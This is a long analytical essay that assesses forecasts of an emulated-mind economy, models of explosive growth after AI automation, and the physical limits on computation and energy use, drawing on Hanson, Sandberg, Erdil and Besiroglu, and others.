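If a forecast depends on ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent. At 95 per cent a step it would be about 60 per cent, but few findings about human behaviour deserve that much confidence when applied to minds nobody has observed. Not all the book's claims depend on one another, though. Hanson's two pages on how ems swear could be wrong without affecting what he says about pipes.

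Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* raises the related danger of the conjunction fallacy. People often find a story more believable as it gains details, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Professional futurists usually write several scenarios to cover a range of possibilities, while Hanson wrote one.

Hanson accepts the arithmetic and, in a passage that Sandberg quotes, puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". He offers the scenario as a consistent baseline that other people can vary. If his key assumptions hold, he expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations. Without assuming they hold, he expects it to inform at least 10 per cent.

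A baseline can be useful even if it never comes true, because it shows which assumptions matter. Nobody could check the percentages, though, since Hanson gives no test for whether an analysis has "usefully informed" a situation. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would radically alter the result. Slower economic growth is a good candidate. It would remove one reason for ems to run fast, and slower ems could live much further apart, so an error about growth could also make the forecast about cities wrong. Baum likewise calls the scenario a valuable baseline, but notes that Hanson discusses variations only briefly, near the end.

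### Would emulations be docile?

Caplan thought one mistaken premise undermined most of the detail. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he asked why employers who could copy anyone would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He argued that such ems would have no use for clans and would rarely disagree. He also asked why owners would not use pain to motivate ems. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb, and Caplan considered that fear a powerful motivator.

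Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain don't motivate those people. Such threats seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, not for work that needs initiative or careful thought. Alexander similarly worried that firms would drug ems and remove their sexual desire so that they thought only about their task. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, that people notice hidden problems when their minds wander, and that people who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships.

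Caplan made his best argument later, on Econlib in July 2016. He held that the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that employers don't know what the worker can really do. Copying would end that ignorance, because an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved and punish any later copy that did worse.

Competition would select for productive ems (emulated minds), but it is much harder to forecast what a productive em would be like. Owners could compare copies with different temperaments and keep whichever type paid best. They might find that contented or stubborn copies produce more than frightened ones. Hanson's evidence cannot settle this, because it comes from present-day workers, whose employers cannot run that experiment.

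Caplan had estimated that if he was right about docility, at least 90 per cent of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* Caplan lowered the figure to 80 per cent. Hanson counted 19 usable verdicts in Caplan's comments. Twelve were disagreements, and Hanson attributed six of those to the docility premise. This was a small sample of one critic's opinions, with no outcomes to check them against. But if one premise accounts for half the disagreements, the steps in the forecast are not independent, and many details could be wrong together.

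### Borrowing from other fields

Hanson asked Caplan for academic sources, and Caplan referred him to the economics of slavery. Hanson read some of it and published a summary on Overcoming Bias, *The Future of Slavery*, saying he had found no support for the claim that all ems would be slaves. Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that parts of the summary were wrong and others were open to dispute. Hansen, an economic historian, had no idea what an em was and was not taking sides. His complaint raises doubts about a method that requires one person to report accurately what experts in dozens of fields believe.

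Sandberg expected specialists to dispute much that Hanson presents as uncontroversial, and wondered in particular about his generalizations on farmers and foragers. Hanson holds that poor societies favour conformity, religion and hard work, as farmers did, while rich ones return towards foragers' more relaxed values. Since ems will be poor, he expects them to be conservative. Caplan objected that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and Hanson replied that he meant a specific group of values that differs strongly between poor and rich nations. But someone could use the same theory to predict that ems would be liberal, because they would be copies of some of today's most successful people. Hanson gives more weight to their poverty, which is his own judgement rather than a consensus.

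*The Age of Em* covers war in only about two and a half pages. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, argues that ems would compete over status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which are hard to divide, so disputes over them would be hard to settle peacefully. Preparing for war could also produce strong central governments, which Hanson's markets might not survive.

### What earlier forecasters got right

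Hanson defends detailed forecasting partly by citing its record. The costs of batteries and solar cells fall predictably as manufacturers make more of them. When researchers scored about a thousand published technology forecasts, the predicted dates were significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, got population right, along with 80 per cent of its predictions about computers and communication and half of those about other technology. Members of Xanadu, an early hypertext project that Hanson worked on, anticipated important features of the World Wide Web.

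In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander objected that nearly all of these looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most were simple numerical estimates. The only example comparable in scope to Hanson's book was a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins predicted what life would be like a century later. Alexander judged that at most 8 of its 28 predictions were even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world and cameras that send pictures around the world, but he also expected peas as large as beets, the extermination of all insects, and cities with no traffic at street level.

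The count is one reader's judgement, and 8 out of 28 is probably much better than guessing, since a forecast about the next century can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. But anyone who had planned around the whole article would have been wrong most of the time. Hanson also chose Watkins as an example of success, so a fair sample of forecasts from 1900 would presumably be less accurate.

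Watkins did best when he took a technology slightly beyond what existed and predicted that people would have it. He did badly when he assumed that society would become more efficient, as when he predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Alexander saw the same assumption in Hanson's expectation that competition will lead ems to adopt the best institutions, including prediction markets. Hanson has promoted these markets, which let people bet on future events, for decades. Baum also suspected that Hanson had built his hopes for present-day society into the ems' world.

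## Forecasts of economic growth after human labour is automated

Hanson's account of em life relies heavily on his estimate that the economy would double about every month. Economists have two ways to estimate how fast output would grow once machines do people's work, and neither requires knowing what the machines will invent. One is to extend the pattern of past accelerations in growth. The other is to model what causes growth and work out what changes when machines replace workers and researchers.

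### Extrapolating from past accelerations

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates come from population figures and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. Only two of the 54 data points are for dates before 10,000 BC.

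Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the series well. He added the growth of the largest animal brains over the last 550 million years as an earlier mode. The table gives each mode's doubling time. To forecast the next mode, he assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier mode had.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
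|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 16 days |

The last column divides the industrial doubling time, about 2,300 days, by each speed-up. Hanson gives the range as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

One of the three similar ratios compares the size of brains with the size of an economy, so only two can count as evidence of a pattern. If speed-ups are random draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that the next draw falls outside the range of the *n* earlier ones is 2/(*n* + 1). That chance is one half with three earlier draws and two thirds with two.

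The ratios also depend on how Hanson combined the modes. In the fit above, he allowed neighbouring modes to complement or replace each other. When he instead added exponential curves, he needed four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 20 days to four years. Both fits match the history closely, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent. Hanson then refitted them using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the other fit, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold, so the fit that gives the more precise forecast of the next doubling time did worse in this test.

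That fit has not matched later growth well, either. It puts the midpoint of the transition to the industrial mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year around then, eventually rising to more than 11 per cent. World output has actually been growing by about 3 per cent a year.

Hanson's figures also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email from June 1998, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. His dates for the start of the new mode are even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on what he assumed to be constant from one mode to the next.

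Economists disagree about whether growth within a mode is exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, rather than by a similar percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its annual growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent over 50 years.

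Growth has sped up by a factor of 50 or more twice in history, so today's rate need not be permanent. But two cases are too few to show that it will happen again, or to estimate how large another speed-up would be. They also give no reason to think that automation would cause one.

### How output and research feed each other

Output pays for machines and research, research raises productivity, and higher productivity raises output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review what standard growth models imply when machines can do all the work in this loop. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that each doubling of US research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent.

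If an economy with a fixed number of workers doubles its machines and buildings, output rises by about 23 per cent, because capital accounts for roughly 30 per cent of production. Doubling research as well brings the total rise to about 54 per cent. Because output less than doubles, the economy cannot keep doubling its investment, and growth slows unless the population grows.

If machines can do all the work, investors can double labour as well as capital. Doubling both doubles output, and the extra research raises it by another 25 per cent, to 2.5 times its old level. Each round of investment more than pays for the next, so growth accelerates. This would still happen if land or energy were scarce, as long as doubling labour and capital alone raised output by more than about 60 per cent.

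A simple equation describes the possible outcomes:

d*x*/d*t* = *a*·*x*^(1+*b*)

Here *x* is output, which starts at 1; *a* is the initial growth rate; and *b* measures how the growth rate depends on output. The growth rate at any moment is *a*·*x*^*b*. As the economy grows, this rate stays constant if *b* is zero, falls if *b* is negative, and rises if *b* is positive. The table shows output for an initial growth rate of 3 per cent.

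| Years | *b* = −0.5 | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 66 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

When *b* is 0.5, the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − 0.015*t*)². The part in brackets reaches zero after about 67 years, and *x* becomes infinite. The equation must stop being accurate before then, because it leaves out everything that would slow such an economy down, including the time it takes to build a factory and the physical limits on growth. The date also depends heavily on *b*, and ranges from 133 years away if *b* is 0.25 to 33 years away if *b* is 1.

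Growth curves that reach infinity at a specific date have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published one in *Science* in which the human population became infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed instead. When Hanson fitted such curves to world output, the best fit became infinite in 2004.

Growth could also become very fast without any new research, because companies could build workers. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. They calculate that this would happen if an AI system as productive as an average American worker cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of income that people save. They estimate that such a system would cost $15,000, based on a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, saving 20 per cent of income would be enough. But 10¹⁶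 operations a second is also a credible estimate, and it would raise the price to $150,000, so people would have to save their entire income. The calculation omits the cost of robots, which would make explosive growth harder to reach, though cheaper chips would make it easier.

Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40 per cent in Hanson's formal model of machine intelligence. At that rate the economy would double in about two years, roughly 50 times longer than the two weeks Hanson estimated from history. Since the same economist reached both figures, the gap suggests that the methods do little to constrain the rate.

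### Tasks that resist automation

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose work Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. Production involves many different tasks, and a few essential ones that are hard to automate can keep growth modest even when machines do nearly all the others.

Suppose building a house takes ten hours of work, one hour on each of ten tasks, and machines take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost. If the builders all move to the tenth task, the same workforce can finish ten times as many houses, but improving the machines further would not increase that number, because each house still needs an hour of human work.

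Output can rise at most tenfold here because nothing can replace the tenth task. In most production, people can substitute to some extent by using more of what has become cheap and less of what is still expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is zero when no substitution is possible. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the largest factor by which output can rise can be written as (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)), where *f* is the share of tasks that machines cannot do and σ is less than 1.

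| Share of tasks that resist automation | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10 per cent | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 per cent | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which would make the limits very high. But those estimates are for substitution between capital and labour across the whole US economy, and individual tasks may be harder to replace. Nobody has a good estimate of *f* either.

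The objection therefore limits how much output can rise, but not how fast. A 100-fold rise is explosive growth if it takes less than about 18 years, but averages less than 5 per cent a year if it takes a century.

Most of the acceleration would come late. If σ is one half and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, automation adds about 2 per cent a year to output at first, 4 per cent when half the tasks are left to workers, and 20 per cent when a tenth are left. Growth speeds up because the workers freed from each automated task move to a shrinking number of remaining tasks.

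Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections in all and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, for example, they point out that England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers got them out anyway. The comparison is imperfect because a large data centre is much harder to smuggle than a blueprint. They accept that governments could control the largest training runs for some time.

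Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be high. With nine independent objections, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right, that chance is 61 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is lower because the objections are correlated, with several depending on σ being small. They conclude that if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", and they consider any probability below 20 per cent unreasonable. They also cite an earlier report by Tom Davidson, which put the chance at 30 per cent. These probabilities are judgements about which model applies.

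### Evidence so far

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics. In one of his simulations, information technology improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution between inputs (σ) is 1.25. When σ is above 1, businesses switch to an input so readily as it gets cheaper that they spend a growing share of their money on it. Capital's share of income therefore slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant.

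The model makes six predictions about whether various statistics should rise or fall. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that the best estimates contradict four of them. The model also predicts that productivity growth should speed up, but *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that it was slowing. By these tests, the singularity would not come before 2100.

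Nordhaus's data predate current AI systems, but newer evidence also shows little effect on output. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, or less than 0.3 per cent a year.

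These statistics are poor evidence on whether automation will eventually bring gains, because the early years would look the same whether the gains came late or never came.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who cite the survey, look at an earlier stage, when AI speeds up AI research. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without more researchers or computer chips. Their condition has the same form as the equation above. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes further improvements come more than 1 per cent faster, which corresponds to a positive *b*. If the effect is smaller, progress slows.

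They estimate the condition for the loop to sustain itself from three figures. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so they need a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. Research effort, measured in both people and computing power, has also roughly tripled each year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points alone would have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

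The actual effect appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic surveyed its engineers in 2026, and they estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if the whole increase came from those 16 points, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers probably overestimated the increase, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

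The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Replacing the tripling with that estimate, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the engineers' figure. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, and faster growth in effort raises the threshold unless algorithms also improve faster. In a 2026 note for the research organisation METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

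The bottleneck objection applies to AI research too. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI improves only one of them, making that process free would only double efficiency. Some research steps must also wait for the results of others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report in which the economist Trammell, who worked with Cunningham, argues that limits on parallel research could delay a singularity even after research is automated.

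Investment creates a second feedback loop, since more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it grows more than 100-fold in four years, and companies cannot keep paying for this unless chips get much cheaper or the economy grows much faster. Local opposition is another obstacle, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

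Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might have little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because software and mathematics give quick feedback on whether an answer is right. AI could then solve long-standing mathematical problems while construction and nursing changed slowly.

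### What a growth rate leaves out

Statisticians measure total output by adding up what buyers pay for houses, haircuts, computer chips and other goods and services. The same growth equations would describe a thousandfold rise in output whether it consisted mainly of medicine, weapons or machines for making more machines.

Measured output also depends on who is buying. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AIs could own property and spend money, output would partly reflect what they wanted. If humans did all the buying and insisted on human therapists and chess players, measured output might grow slowly while energy use, chip production and military strength grew explosively.

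These equations also leave out ownership. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation assumes that people save a fifth of their income, whether billions of people own the machines or one company does. But ownership could greatly affect how much the owners save. If a singleton saved only 5 per cent of its income, AI workers would have to cost about $2,000 each for growth to reach 30 per cent a year. The singleton could also decide not to grow at all.

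## Physical limits on computation, energy and growth

Growth equations that reach infinity leave out the physical limits on an economy. Those limits apply to any agent, whatever it wants and however intelligent it is, so forecasters can calculate them without knowing what a superintelligence would invent. It is harder to judge how much the limits help predict what it would do.

### The cost of erasing a bit

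A bit is a unit of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. To erase a bit is to reset it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why there is a minimum. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so erasing a bit can't destroy the information in it. Unless the computer moves that information to another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

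The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An agent that captured all of it could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at 300 kelvins. A shell around the Sun that radiated all this power at 300 kelvins would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvins the agent could erase ten times as many bits with the same power, but the shell would need 10,000 times the area because colder surfaces radiate heat much more slowly.

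Many operations erase nothing, however. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it is reversible, meaning that its input can always be worked out from its output. AND outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three pairs of inputs all give 0, so AND loses information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible operations alone. A reversible version of AND has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and all three original inputs can still be worked out from the outputs. After copying out its answer, the computer can run its steps backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

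Reversible computing therefore avoids Landauer's energy limit for the calculation itself, but not for some other things a computer has to do. Correcting an error is irreversible, because it turns several possible wrong states into the same right one. Making blank memory for new data also takes *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) adds that a mind observing an unpredictable world takes in information it may be unable to erase reversibly. The limit of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for a Sun-powered mind at room temperature therefore applies to irreversible erasure rather than to all computation.

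### How much one kilogram could compute

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can compute. A system with average energy *E* takes at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*², and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not raise the limit, because each would run more slowly.

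How much information a computer can store depends on how many physical states it can be in. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre could store about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. To store that much, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Running at full speed, it would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, correcting them would take slightly more power than the Sun produces.

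A computer made of ordinary matter could not come close to this speed, but Lloyd estimates that one storing a bit on each atomic nucleus could still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. That is 10²⁵ times the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Erdil and Besiroglu guessed for a human brain, although the two kinds of operation may not be equivalent.

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is a more general limit on storage. It gives the most information *I*, in bits, that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold, where *c* is the speed of light:

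*I* ≤ 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so a kilogram inside it could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate, so the bound is too loose to matter for most purposes. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5,000 terabytes. Physicists do not know whether anyone could compute with one, because they have no complete theory of quantum gravity.

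### Delay and heat in large computers

More matter allows more computing, but the parts of a larger computer take longer to communicate. Enthusiasts in the 1990s called planet-sized computers "Jupiter brains". Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that light would take 0.04 seconds to cross one with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, so the whole machine could stay synchronised at no more than about 25 cycles a second. A processor that completed a cycle in a trillionth of a second would run 40 billion cycles while a signal crossed the machine. In a human brain, by contrast, a signal crosses in roughly the time a neuron takes to fire again.

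The delay that would keep fast ems in the same city would also limit the size of a single mind. Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before the delay began to slow it down. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 30 metres. A larger mind could still work as a hierarchy, in which small units react quickly and higher levels coordinate them slowly. Human brains do something like this, since people often react to something before they are conscious of it. Physics does not determine whether such a hierarchy would be one mind or a society of many.

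Heat is another obstacle, because a computer's volume grows faster than its surface. If a spherical computer produces *P* watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface, its largest possible radius in metres is

*R* = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × *T*⁴/*P*

where *T* is the highest temperature it can survive. A computer that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of only two kilometres, even at 3,600 kelvins, where ordinary materials melt. Running more slowly helps a great deal. In one type of circuit that Sandberg considers, cutting the speed to 3 per cent cuts the heat a thousandfold, so the radius can be a thousand times larger. The larger computer would do about 30 million times as much computing in total. Coolant pipes and external radiators allow larger sizes too, but pipes take up space and so lengthen the delays.

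Sandberg's 1999 design for a Jupiter brain depends heavily on reversible computing. The brain is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, kept at 4 kelvins. At that temperature it can radiate about 10 billion watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. Its processors could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, so at full speed they could erase only about one bit per 40 million billion operations.

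### When energy growth would have to stop

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) reports that world energy use averaged about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, in 2024 and has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1965. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,100 times as much. At 2 per cent growth, energy use would reach that level in ln(6,100)/ln(1.02) years, or about 440. The table gives the result for other growth rates and for the Sun's whole output.

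| Growth in energy use | Years to the sunlight Earth absorbs | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 880 | 3,070 |
| 2 per cent a year | 440 | 1,540 |
| 3 per cent a year | 290 | 1,030 |
| 30 per cent a year | 33 | 117 |
| Doubling every month | 1 | 4 |

The last two rows use Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth and Hanson's estimate for the em economy, with energy use growing as fast as output. An economy that doubled every month could continue doing so for at most about four years unless it used much less energy per unit of output. The faster the growth economists forecast after automation, the sooner physical limits would end it.

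On Earth, growth would have to stop well before energy use matched the sunlight the planet absorbs, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If a source such as nuclear fusion supplied as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the planet would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. To do that, it would have to warm by about 50 degrees Celsius, even without any change in the atmosphere. Gurovich cites a calculation by Balbi and Lingam in which energy growth of 1 per cent a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Growth could continue in space, where the waste heat might be visible to distant astronomers.

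Expanding to other stars would not sustain exponential growth for long. At 2 per cent a year, energy use would grow from the Sun's output to that of 100 billion stars in about 1,300 years, but light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Even if an agent spread in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it controlled would grow only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years that volume would be growing by about 0.3 per cent a year, and after 10,000 years by about 0.03 per cent.

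These dates are much less certain than the limits. Gurovich found that a straight line, rising by 0.24 terawatts a year, fits the data on energy use since 1965 as well as exponential growth does. At that rate, energy use would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to reach the Sun's output, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich concludes that civilizations are unlikely ever to capture a star's whole output. Sixty years of data from one civilization cannot establish that, especially since machines did not build more machines without human labour in any of those years. Gurovich accepts that a new technology or expansion into space could restore exponential growth.

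Growth could also stop much sooner for other reasons. *The outer limits* (2022) reports the physicist Thomas Murphy's view that growth cannot continue on its current trajectory much longer, because the Earth's resources are finite. His claim is much less general than one based on the Sun's output, since what counts as a resource depends on technology.

### Growing value on a fixed energy supply

An economy might keep growing after its energy use stops growing, by producing things that people value more. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that this could not continue for long either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. The galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10¹³⁰ economies the size of today's.

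One objection to physical limits on growth is that value depends on how atoms are arranged, not on how many there are. In an economy where computers do everything, output is the energy supply times the computing done per joule times the value of each computation. The energy supply is limited, and so is the computing that a given amount of matter can do. Even a 10⁵⁰-fold improvement in efficiency would sustain growth of 2 per cent a year for only about 5,800 years. Nearly all later growth would have to come from computations that people, or whatever minds existed by then, valued more and more highly.

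Hanson considered whether virtual reality could provide that value. He thought people would enjoy it, but doubted it could be so many times better than present life. His doubt is a judgement about preferences, and no law of physics rules out a mind that would pay almost anything for a particular experience.

The price of energy gives a better reason to doubt that value could outgrow energy indefinitely. If output kept rising while the total energy bill stayed the same, a single company could eventually afford to buy all the energy. Companies would bid the price up well before that, as long as they could use more energy to make something that sold. Output could far exceed the cost of energy only if buyers mainly wanted things that extra energy could not help to produce. The physical size of an economy is therefore easier to predict than its measured value.

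Hanson concluded that within a million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which the population could grow. Incomes would then fall to subsistence level, with or without ems or any other particular technology, unless a singleton or an enforceable agreement limited reproduction.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Knowing a physical limit is not always enough to predict how an agent would respond to it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, tried to predict behaviour from Landauer's formula. Erasing a bit takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling as it expands. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore take control of a large region, then save its energy until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through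 hot summers, and offer it as a possible reason we see no aliens.

The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins and will cool to a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it is now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy at that point would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe would today.

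Sandberg and colleagues expect the practical gain to be smaller. Near the universe's final temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 100 million billion years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, further cooling also stops making stored bits more reliable. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. That might be a sensible time to start computing, and the gain would still be about 300 million-fold.

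Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in this argument. The heat from erasing bits does not have to go into the background radiation, because the universe has many other places to put it. Suppose a civilization has one hot object and one cold object. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting disorder, or entropy, into the cold object until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, so the civilization can erase as many now as it could in a trillion years.

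A civilization would benefit from waiting for the sky to cool only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Its last source of power would then be the temperature difference between that matter and the sky. In the model that Bennett and colleagues use, if the matter were 100 times hotter than the sky, waiting until the sky had cooled enough to make that ratio 10,000 would let the civilization erase about 100 times as many bits. Until a civilization reaches that stage, the cooling sky gives it an extra reason to take control of more matter.

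Both sides accept Landauer's principle and assume the same goal, but they disagree about where the entropy can go, so one forecasts dormant civilizations and the other forecasts active, expanding ones. The rebuttal by Bennett and colleagues is convincing for the present universe, although they warn that their model leaves out some effects of expanding space.

Besides thermodynamics, the aestivation forecast by Sandberg and colleagues relied on the assumptions that a civilization would care about the distant future, could defend its territory, and was close enough to a singleton to stop its members from using the energy early. Sandberg had been more cautious in 1999, when he wrote that the exact uses of very large computers "cannot be predicted" because they would depend on what their builders wanted.

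### If the physics is wrong

Future discoveries might overturn these limits. In *TECH*, an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (1999) responded to a news article with "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains". He imagined folding whole Jupiter brains into pockets of space larger inside than outside, and mocked whoever had brought up fundamental physical limits in a discussion of the Singularity the year before. Sandberg's 1999 review considers wormholes, or shortcuts through space. If people could build them, a mind could spread across the universe with almost no delay. But holding one open would require negative energy, and physicists do not know whether anyone could produce enough of it.

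The limits are not all equally vulnerable to new discoveries, because they rest on different things.

| Limit | What it rests on | What would get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from erasing a bit | The second law of thermodynamics | A process that breaks the second law |
| Signal delay | Relativity | Wormholes, or signals faster than light |
| Operations per second per kilogram | Quantum mechanics and relativity | An energy source other than the computer's own mass |
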